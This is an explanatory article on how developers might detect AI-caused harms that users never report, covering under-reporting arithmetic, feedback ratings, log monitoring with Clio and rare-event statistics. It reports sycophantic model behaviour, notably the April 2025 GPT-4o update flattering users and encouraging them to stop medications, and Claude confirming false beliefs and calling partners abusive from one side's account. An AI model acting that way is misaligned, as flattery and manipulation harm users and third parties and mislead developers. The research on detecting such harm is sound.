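# Detecting real-world harms from AI outputs that no user ever reports

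## How can an AI output do harm that nobody reports?

An AI system can give a wrong answer or steer someone into a bad decision without the company that built it ever finding out. A harm is unreported if an AI output contributed to it and no report of it reaches that company. Developers judge the reliability of their systems partly by the complaints they get, so a harm that produces no complaint looks to them like a success. Medicine has the same problem with drugs and hospital errors, and medical researchers have measured how far reports fall short of actual harm. Similar measurement has hardly begun for AI.

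A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London, who did not have diabetes, received a letter inviting him to the UK's yearly diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, linked the letter to an AI summary in his medical record. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the entry appeared. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that drafts summaries of incoming documents for a member of staff to check. The summary left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, shortness of breath, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of medicines with doses. It also gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, the staff member spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one,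 which presumably led to the screening invitation.

The patient worried for a while, then put the letter down to an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. They went through his history together, he asked for his full records, and he found the entry marked "generated by Annie AI". Without the blood test, heart disease and diabetes might still be in his file for the next doctor to rely on, perhaps in an emergency. Another health service worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know there was an issue. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes similar stories from patients who found AI errors in their notes that professionals had missed.

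### Errors, harms and incidents

A developer builds the model, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation, as the GP practice did. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction in *Article 3* (European Commission), but it calls the developer a "provider" and doesn't count people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Someone asking a chatbot about his own rash is only a user. If a company builds a product on another firm's model and sells it to a hospital, a complaint from the ward has to get through both the hospital and the company before it reaches the people who trained the model.

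The user is whoever asked for the output, here the practice's staff. The patient was a third party, a person or organization affected by an AI output they did not ask for.

An error is a fault in the output, while a harm is damage to somebody or something. An error doesn't always do harm. If the staff member had saved the corrected version, the summary would have been just as wrong, but nobody would have suffered. Harm can also happen without an error, as when a fraudster uses a well-written letter to cheat a pensioner. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, has a coding category for cases where a working system does harm because of how someone uses it.

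The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes near misses among hazards, and counts psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property. The wording leaves open whether an evening's worry over a letter counts as harm.

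Other definitions of an incident differ, which affects how many are counted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harms as well as harms. Another collection, AIAAIC, requires an event that "becomes public". Under that definition, a harm that nobody hears of is not an incident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Laws use a narrower category, the serious incident, which is one grave enough that a law requires someone to report it. The threshold varies from law to law. The paper also lists as an open problem whether to count one incident or many when one fault in one model hurts many people.

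### Three ways for a harm to stay out of sight

Sometimes a user is harmed and never finds out. Someone asks a chatbot which expenses to deduct, the answer leaves one out, and the person pays a few hundred pounds too much in tax, with nothing ever revealing the mistake. A harm can also build up too slowly for the user to notice. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives the example of a socially isolated user who comes to depend on a chatbot at the expense of human relationships. The user sees only one exchange at a time, which gives little sign of the problem, but the drift over months may be visible in the developer's aggregate data.

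In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) used the term "unperceived injurious experience" for a harm that the victim doesn't recognize as harm. One of their examples is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them with trouble breathing. Asbestosis became something to claim compensation for only when they stopped seeing it as normal.

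In other cases the user does notice the harm, but only later and outside the conversation. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about visa rules, gets a wrong answer and thanks it. A week later she learns the truth at the check-in desk and has to rebook her flight. She will tell her friends, but she is unlikely to write to the developer. Felstiner and colleagues describe this habit of taking a grievance to people close to them rather than to the party responsible. The developer's record shows only a customer who seemed satisfied.

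Some of the harm falls on people who never used the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to gather reports from everyone a system affects, including the loved ones of chatbot users, patients whose doctors use AI to write notes, and loan applicants assessed by an algorithm. A rejected applicant has no thumbs-down button and may not know that an algorithm was involved. The London patient was in this position, but the entry happened to carry a label.

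Where to look for evidence of an unreported harm depends on whether it affected the user or a third party. If a user is harmed without realizing it, the developer may still have the conversation, even if nobody flagged it. If a third party is harmed, the developer's logs may contain the output but no record of the person it harmed.

### What a report has to survive

Before a developer hears of a harm, someone has to notice it, connect it to an AI system, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. The report then has to reach the developer rather than stop at the shop, clinic or employer that deployed the system.

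It is often hard to attribute a harm to AI, which means establishing that an AI system contributed to it and which version did. In the London case, the label showed where the text came from, but people still disagreed about the cause. Noble called the episode a one-off case of human error. The other health service worker thought such human errors "fairly inevitable" if the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate. Both can be right, since a harm can have several causes, but a practice that records the episode as human error has little reason to write to the toolmaker. Even a large number of complaints does not by itself establish cause, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make the general point in *Position* that a sound assessment of AI's effects needs causal evidence linking them to its use.

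Felstiner and colleagues describe three steps that lead to a legal dispute: naming (seeing that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They argue that most cases drop out in the early stages. A case of food poisoning must pass through more steps to be counted. In the model used by FoodNet, the US surveillance network for foodborne illness, a sick person must seek care, someone must send a specimen to a laboratory, the laboratory must run the right test and find the organism, and the result must reach a health department. FoodNet surveys laboratories, physicians and the public to collect information on each step. Anyone who wanted to estimate AI harms from reports would need similar information.

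Some invented numbers show how fast the losses add up. Suppose an AI system contributes to 10,000 harms in a year.

- People notice 50% of them, which leaves 5,000.
- They attribute 20% of those to AI, which leaves 1,000.
- In 10% of those cases the person knows of a channel for reporting, which leaves 100.
- Of those people, 30% send a report, which leaves 30.

If every report reaches the developer, it receives 30 reports for 10,000 harms, an under-reporting rate of 99.7%. If deployers don't forward half of the reports, the developer receives 15.

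Because the shares multiply, nearly all harms can go unreported even if no single step fails completely. Raising the smallest share can therefore increase reports the most. If people noticed every harm and nothing else changed, the 30 reports would become 60. If instead everyone who had traced a harm to AI also knew where to report it, the 30 would become 300, but 9,700 harms would still go unreported.

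The 30 are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the 10,000. Felstiner and colleagues expect people's social position to affect whether they get past each step, and the kind of harm matters as well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed so readily that it encouraged users to stop taking their medications. Complaints spread online, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues explain that this fault was easy to catch because it seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that hurts a small group of people in a dull way would be harder to catch.

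### Why fewer reports need not mean less harm

Now suppose the developer improves the system, halving both errors and harms, so that 5,000 harms remain. The remaining errors are harder to see, and the share of harms that people notice drops from 50% to 10%. With the other percentages unchanged, people notice 500 harms, attribute 100 of them to AI, know of a reporting channel in 10 of those cases and send 3 reports. Reports have fallen tenfold, although harms have only halved. A developer who assumed that the old ratio of reports to harms still held would estimate 1,000 harms, a fifth of the true number.

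The same three reports would fit other histories just as well:

| Invented scenario | Harms | Share noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 30 |
| Harms halve, and are harder to notice | 5,000 | 10% | 3 |
| Harms fall tenfold, and are as easy to notice as before | 1,000 | 50% | 3 |
| Harms double, and are much harder to notice | 20,000 | 2.5% | 3 |

Such a drop in the share noticed is plausible, though its size is an empirical question. Developers tend to fix the faults that people complain about, which are the faults people can see. Users also have less reason to check a system that is usually right. The summary in London placed a hospital in "Health City", a fairly obvious sign of error. A better tool would get the address right, and a wrong diagnosis under a correct address is harder to catch. Reports can also rise while harm is falling, because of a clearer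 complaint form or a burst of news about AI mistakes.

Calculating a rate of harm also requires a measure of exposure, which is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven. If the 10,000 harms came from 10 million conversations, the rate is one in every thousand. If that rate then halves while the number of conversations triples, the total rises to 15,000. The system is now safer per conversation but causes more harm overall, and a count of reports alone would not distinguish it from a system that had become less safe per conversation.

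### Why tests before release cannot settle it

Unlike reports, tests have a known number of attempts, so they can give a proper error rate. Estimating harm from that rate is harder. Total harms are roughly the number of conversations, times the share that contain an error, times the share of those errors that hurt someone. With 10 million conversations, errors in 1% of them and harm from one error in ten, that gives the 10,000 from before. A test can estimate the 1%, but the share of errors that cause harm depends on who reads the answer, what they do with it and whether anybody checks it. In London, it depended on which version of a file a member of staff saved.

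Even the 1% found in testing may not hold in real use. Real questions often differ dramatically from test questions, as *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out, and people change how they ask as they get used to a model. Testers look for the failures they can anticipate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on psychological harm from chatbots, describes gaps both before and after release: testing beforehand is finite by design, while studies of bad outcomes arrive only after the harm has accumulated and typically rely on information missing from the system's operating data. Some harms involve no faulty output at all. *Whose Risks Count?* has a "systemic" category for harms that exist only in aggregate, for instance in labour markets, and testers could pass every answer while such a harm was growing.

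The remaining option is to monitor what happens after release, but sources differ on how much developers can detect. Sidhu and colleagues think that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, so finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Those people are often badly placed to notice them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* is more hopeful about the developer's aggregate data and argues for a duty to look, but it concedes that to detect what users cannot, a developer must build ways to observe them more closely.

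## What do ratings and complaints inside the product measure?

A developer's most direct evidence of harm is in-product feedback, which consists of thumbs up or down, complaint forms, and users' reactions in their later messages. This feedback is attached to a conversation, so the developer can see what the user asked and what the model answered. But it comes only from users, who usually give it before they know how the advice turned out.

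### How developers collect feedback and what they do with it

ChatGPT and many similar products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, often with a text box for explaining the rating. In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version of the model to a small share of users, keeps the rest on the old one, and looks for differences between the groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one of those usage patterns, how many people come back each day or week, had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025.

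Developers use these figures to decide which version to release, to find faults to fix, and to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If users tend to approve of some harmful kind of answer, the developer gets a misleading measurement, and training may make the model give more answers of that kind.

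### How few people respond

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often Google's programmers rated the answers they got from a coding assistant. They took nine weeks of logs from 372 randomly chosen users who had each made more than ten requests. Those users sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated the answers to about 200 of those messages (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

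Google's 2% is a poor guide to other products, because some get more ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers a chatbot's conversations from August to November 2022 with users who had agreed to share their data. Only about 5% of the chatbot's messages got a thumbs up or thumbs down, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating and 31% of users gave at least one.

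Users' own accounts suggest even higher rates. *Constraining Participation* (2024) presents a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Its percentages imply that about 400 had used the thumbs buttons at some point and about 150 had also sent written comments. Of those who had used the thumbs, 29% said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with Google's logs. The products differ, but survey respondents may also be more likely than other users to press the buttons, and they may overestimate how often they do. When asked why they gave feedback, 94 respondents mentioned commenting on their own use of the tool, and 32 mentioned social or ethical concerns.

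In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational AI to find out why people give so little feedback. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give any. The experienced users did know, but when a conversation went wrong they often rephrased the request, started a new chat, tried another company's model or finished the work by hand. Several participants also admitted to checking answers very little. One described looking at an answer's overall structure as "more of a gut check", and another copied and pasted without thinking when time was short. A mistake in the pasted text may first harm the person who receives it.

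### What people's next messages add

Users who never rate a response may still react to it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models. Liu and colleagues looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying so and supplying a correction, and asking for something the answer left out.

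Follow-up messages cover more conversations than ratings do, and they often include the reason for the user's reaction. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative sentiment in the programmers' follow-ups. It found sentiment in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. In a hand-checked sample, the model's label matched the human one 75% of the time, and it did best on negative messages.

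Estimates of how common implicit feedback is depend heavily on what is counted. Liu and colleagues annotated 34 multi-turn WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted even a request to label the y-axis of a plot, since it implies that the first answer fell short. *WildReward* (2026) applied a narrower definition to 10,000 WildChat exchanges and classified 17% of follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. A third count, cited in *Feedback by Design*, found feedback in about 39,000 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or less than 4%. None of these figures measures the rate of dissatisfaction or harm.

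The signal is also noisy. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback. Nam and colleagues had to add a step to their method because the software kept misclassifying pasted error messages as annoyance.

Even when reactions are detected correctly, users can praise a harmful answer or complain about an appropriate one. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it. If the model helps such a user harass somebody, the developer records positive feedback. *WildReward*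 also describes users complaining about correct refusals. Refusals explain only a little of the negative feedback, however, since they made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

Liu and colleagues also tried training models on the feedback. Rewarding answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints gave mixed results, and in one case lowered a model's score on a benchmark of difficult real requests from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained on the rewritten answers. This often helped with short test questions, but on the harder ones it did worse than training on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests.

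The biggest gap is users who leave without responding to the answer. About a third of the Google conversations ended after one user message, so there was no follow-up to analyse. Some of those users got what they needed, and others may have given up. In the log, someone who believes a wrong answer and leaves to act on it looks the same as someone who got a right answer.

### Why more ratings would not be enough

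Ratings and complaints are limited because few users respond, and those who do can judge only what they can see. A developer can collect more feedback with better buttons, reminders, or software that reads follow-up messages, but even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would still reflect only what users can see.

Suppose 1,000 people get a wrong answer that will cost them money, and 100 of them spot the mistake before they close the conversation. Anyone who rates the answer presses thumbs-down if they spotted the mistake and thumbs-up if they didn't. If 2% of each group rate it, the developer gets 2 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up. If everyone rates it, the developer gets 100 thumbs-down and 900 thumbs-up. Approval is 90% in both cases, even though everyone lost money. The extra ratings are useful because 100 complaints are much easier to find and investigate than 2, but they don't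 reveal the other 900 cases.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, because a user may be happy with a plausible but subtly wrong answer, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. Ratings reveal even less about harm to third parties such as the London patient, since a high rating from the practice's staff would have reflected only how useful they found the summaries. Hearing from people like him requires a reporting channel outside the product.

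### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) checked whether approval drops when a conversation puts the user at risk. They studied Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which comes in three forms. A conversation may distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It may replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's. Or it may take over personal decisions and actions, as when someone sends a partner messages that the AI has written word for word. The term covers the risk and not the harm itself, so it also applies to taking a doctor's advice, which is often wise.

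The team had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, grading the potential for each form of disempowerment from none to severe. Reality distortion was the form most often graded severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development.

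Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because a person who later regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

To study approval, they took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. In the December conversations, some users who had adopted false beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what the AI had confirmed.

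Approval fell well below average where users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values. But the classifier identified these cases largely from expressions of regret, so it selected people who already knew that something had gone wrong. Ratings were lower when users recognized the harm, but they don't show how many other users were harmed and never recognized it, or did so only after leaving.

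Many of the flagged conversations were about someone who wasn't taking part. What other people think or feel was the most common subject of potential reality distortion, and people in the user's life were the most common subject of the moral verdicts. Claude called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" based on one side's account, and some users ended relationships as a result. Some of those verdicts may have been right, and a person leaving an abusive partner may have had good reason to press thumbs-up. If a verdict was wrong, the partner was harmed too, but the rating came from the user who had asked for the verdict.

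The paper gives several reasons for caution about the ratings. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The paper still argues that if users had noticed the disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings should have reflected that.

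Changes in who gives ratings also make trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, or better models may have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of what they rated. Software development's share of rated conversations fell, which is consistent with the second explanation. A developer watching only the ratings could not tell these explanations apart.

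Experiments can supply the missing comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers to interpersonal conflicts from either a sycophantic AI, which flattered and agreed with users too readily, or a non-sycophantic one. They rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted that AI more. Because the researchers collected ratings from participants in both conditions, the difference can't come from which users choose to leave a rating. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Even a single interaction with the sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, which would also hurt the other person involved.

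Whether this preference gets into a finished model depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Many developers use them to train a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. The model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, lacked the strong tilt toward disempowering answers found in the raw ratings, but it did not make such answers much rarer either.

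### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs ratings more directly in training the April update to GPT-4o, which made the model over-agreeable. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, wrote that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

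Engineers produced many candidate versions and put the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. According to the reporters, the team found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process to settle the matter, so it had to choose between good numbers and the impressions of a few experts, and it chose the numbers.

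The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about unearned flattery. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

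The A/B test may have worked as intended. People in the test liked HH, and most users might have continued to like it. The complaints came from the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the most vocal, who recognized flattery and objected to it. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

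The complaints also identified only the extreme case. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered overly sycophantic. One of the first warnings had come that March, in emails to Altman and other leaders from people thrilled with ChatGPT, who wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious a situation can be while a user's messages sound delighted, though the count doesn't establish how much ChatGPT contributed to each one.

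In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Anyone who measured harm by complaints would have wrongly concluded that the new model was more harmful.

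### What ratings are good for

A thumbs-down is still worth investigating. Even in its account of what went wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI said that one "usually means something went wrong". In the study of the 2022 chatbot, crowdworkers who judged messages independently were much less likely to call a message "good" if a user had disliked it. They were more likely to approve of messages that users had liked, so a thumbs-up also contains some information about quality. In the Google data, thumbs and sentiment tended to agree on the 32 turns that had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up.

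Complaints can also be fast. They exposed the GPT-4o fault within a weekend, after A/B tests and OpenAI's other standard checks had missed it. A few detailed complaints may therefore be more useful to a developer looking for harm than a change of a few points in average approval.

Users' approval of advice is not evidence that it did no harm. People often ask for advice because they can't judge the answer themselves. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI reasonably takes the high ratings of "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, as a sign that they value ChatGPT most as an advisor. The research paper on ChatGPT usage, in a passage quoted by National Review, reports that these messages also score higher on an automated measure of user satisfaction. But both measures are about satisfaction, so their agreement doesn't show that the advice was correct.

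## What can a developer find by reading its own logs?

Most conversations end without a rating or a complaint, but the developer often still has the text. It can check a random sample of conversations for errors or signs of harm, even if no user noticed them. The sample will include conversations that users left without responding. The disempowerment study used this method.

People can't read millions of messages a day, and many users would object if they tried. Language models therefore do most of the reading.

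### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations and records several attributes of each. Ordinary code counts the messages, and a model writes a short description of the topic or of the task the user wanted done.
2. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters, placing each one in the cluster whose average is closest to it.
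3. A model reads some conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it.
4. Clio arranges the thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map, which they can colour by another attribute, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

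Analysts can find things this way that they had not thought to look for. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. The company also ran Clio after first letting Claude operate a computer in October 2024, because it doubted it had foreseen every risk.

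To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on topics they had chosen in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify what people are talking about, but little evidence that it can find wrong answers. If Claude gave thousands of people the same bad advice on tax deductions, an analyst might see a cluster labeled "help with tax returns", but someone would still have to check the advice.

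Another part of the study came closer to measuring harm. A Claude model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared the scores with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are automatic filters for harmful content. The two measures, averaged over each cluster, had a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements revealed errors by the classifiers, which wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A comparison like this can expose a weakness in one detector only if the other doesn't share it. This one also looked mainly for users breaking the rules, rather than users hurt by an answer they trusted.

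### What Anthropic's staff can see

In ordinary use, Clio's analysts see the clusters but not the conversations. Four layers of protection are meant to keep private information from them. First, the model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. Second, Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Third, the model that summarizes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private details. Fourth, another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Private information includes anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the last layer.

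These protections also hide some harms. A fault that seriously hurt three people would produce a cluster of three accounts, and Clio would discard it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it therefore drops the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and it can link results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results, and designated reviewers may read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. The company doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

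### Estimating how common a problem is

Logs can also show how common a problem is among users who would never report it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

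The estimate measures users' mental state, not harm that ChatGPT did. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have got a helpful answer from it. The estimate also leaves out anyone who never mentions such thoughts to ChatGPT.

To get closer to measuring harm, OpenAI also graded ChatGPT's replies. It wrote guidelines for good and bad answers, had outside mental health experts review the guidelines, and estimated how often answers in real conversations fell short. It estimated that its latest safeguards and model update reduced substandard answers in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. But it didn't publish the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many substandard answers remain.

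OpenAI published absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model met the guidelines in 91% of them and the previous one in 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The new model's 9% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often real users in crisis get a bad answer.

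Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on which were bad between 71% and 77% of the time. An automatic grader trained to match one clinician would therefore look wrong to another about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI calls the prevalence figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially. The events are so rare that small differences in how OpenAI measures them can change the figures a lot.

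### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of conversations and finds no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm is p, each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, and the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

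Finding no harms in a sample of 3,000 conversations therefore rules out rates above one in 1,000. Across the 10 million conversations in the first section's example, that could still mean as many as 10,000 harms. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer needs to find no harms in a sample of 30,000 conversations.

The bound also requires the checker to recognize every case. If it recognizes only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a kind of harm leaves no trace in the text, the checker recognizes none of it, and no sample is big enough to set a bound.

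For very rare events, a developer may prefer to run a classifier over all its conversations. If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about 100 cases. A classifier that catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would flag about 90 real cases and 1,000 false ones.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
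| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. The classifier is accurate, but there are so many harmless conversations that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of correct flags rises quickly as events become more common. At a rate of 0.15%, about 57% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

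A developer that simply counted flags would put the rate at 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how the classifier behaves. Call the share of conversations flagged q, the share of real cases caught s, and the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged f. Then q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which rearranges to:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Putting 0.109%, 90% and 0.1% into the formula gives the true rate, 0.01%. But if the developer underestimates f by just 0.01 percentage points, believing it is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the formula gives about 0.021%, roughly twice the true rate.

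Checking the flags themselves is usually safer. A careful reviewer who went through all 1,090 would confirm the 90 real cases, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives a total of 100. But finding the catch rate means looking for the 10 cases the classifier missed among almost a million unflagged conversations. A random sample of 30,000 of those conversations would miss all 10 about three-quarters of the time. A developer can therefore learn how many of its flags are false with fairly little work, but it will struggle to learn how many cases it is missing.

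### Checking whether answers are true

A developer can use the same approach to estimate how often its model gets facts wrong. The developer collects real requests, or writes prompts that resemble them, and has a grading model split each answer into separate factual claims and check each one against the web or another source. Using realistic prompts partly addresses a weakness of pre-release tests, which may not resemble real use.

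The error rate a developer finds depends a good deal on whether it counts wrong claims or answers that contain them. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, about 18% of answers will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The rate per answer is closer to what a user experiences, although many of the mistakes will be trivial.

Factual errors are probably much more common than the crises OpenAI was counting, so false alarms are less of a problem. If 1% of answers contain an error, as in the first section's example, about 90% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct. Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A grader that checks claims can catch a wrong visa rule even if the traveller thanked the chatbot for it. It may miss a tax answer that leaves out a deduction, because every sentence in it may be true.

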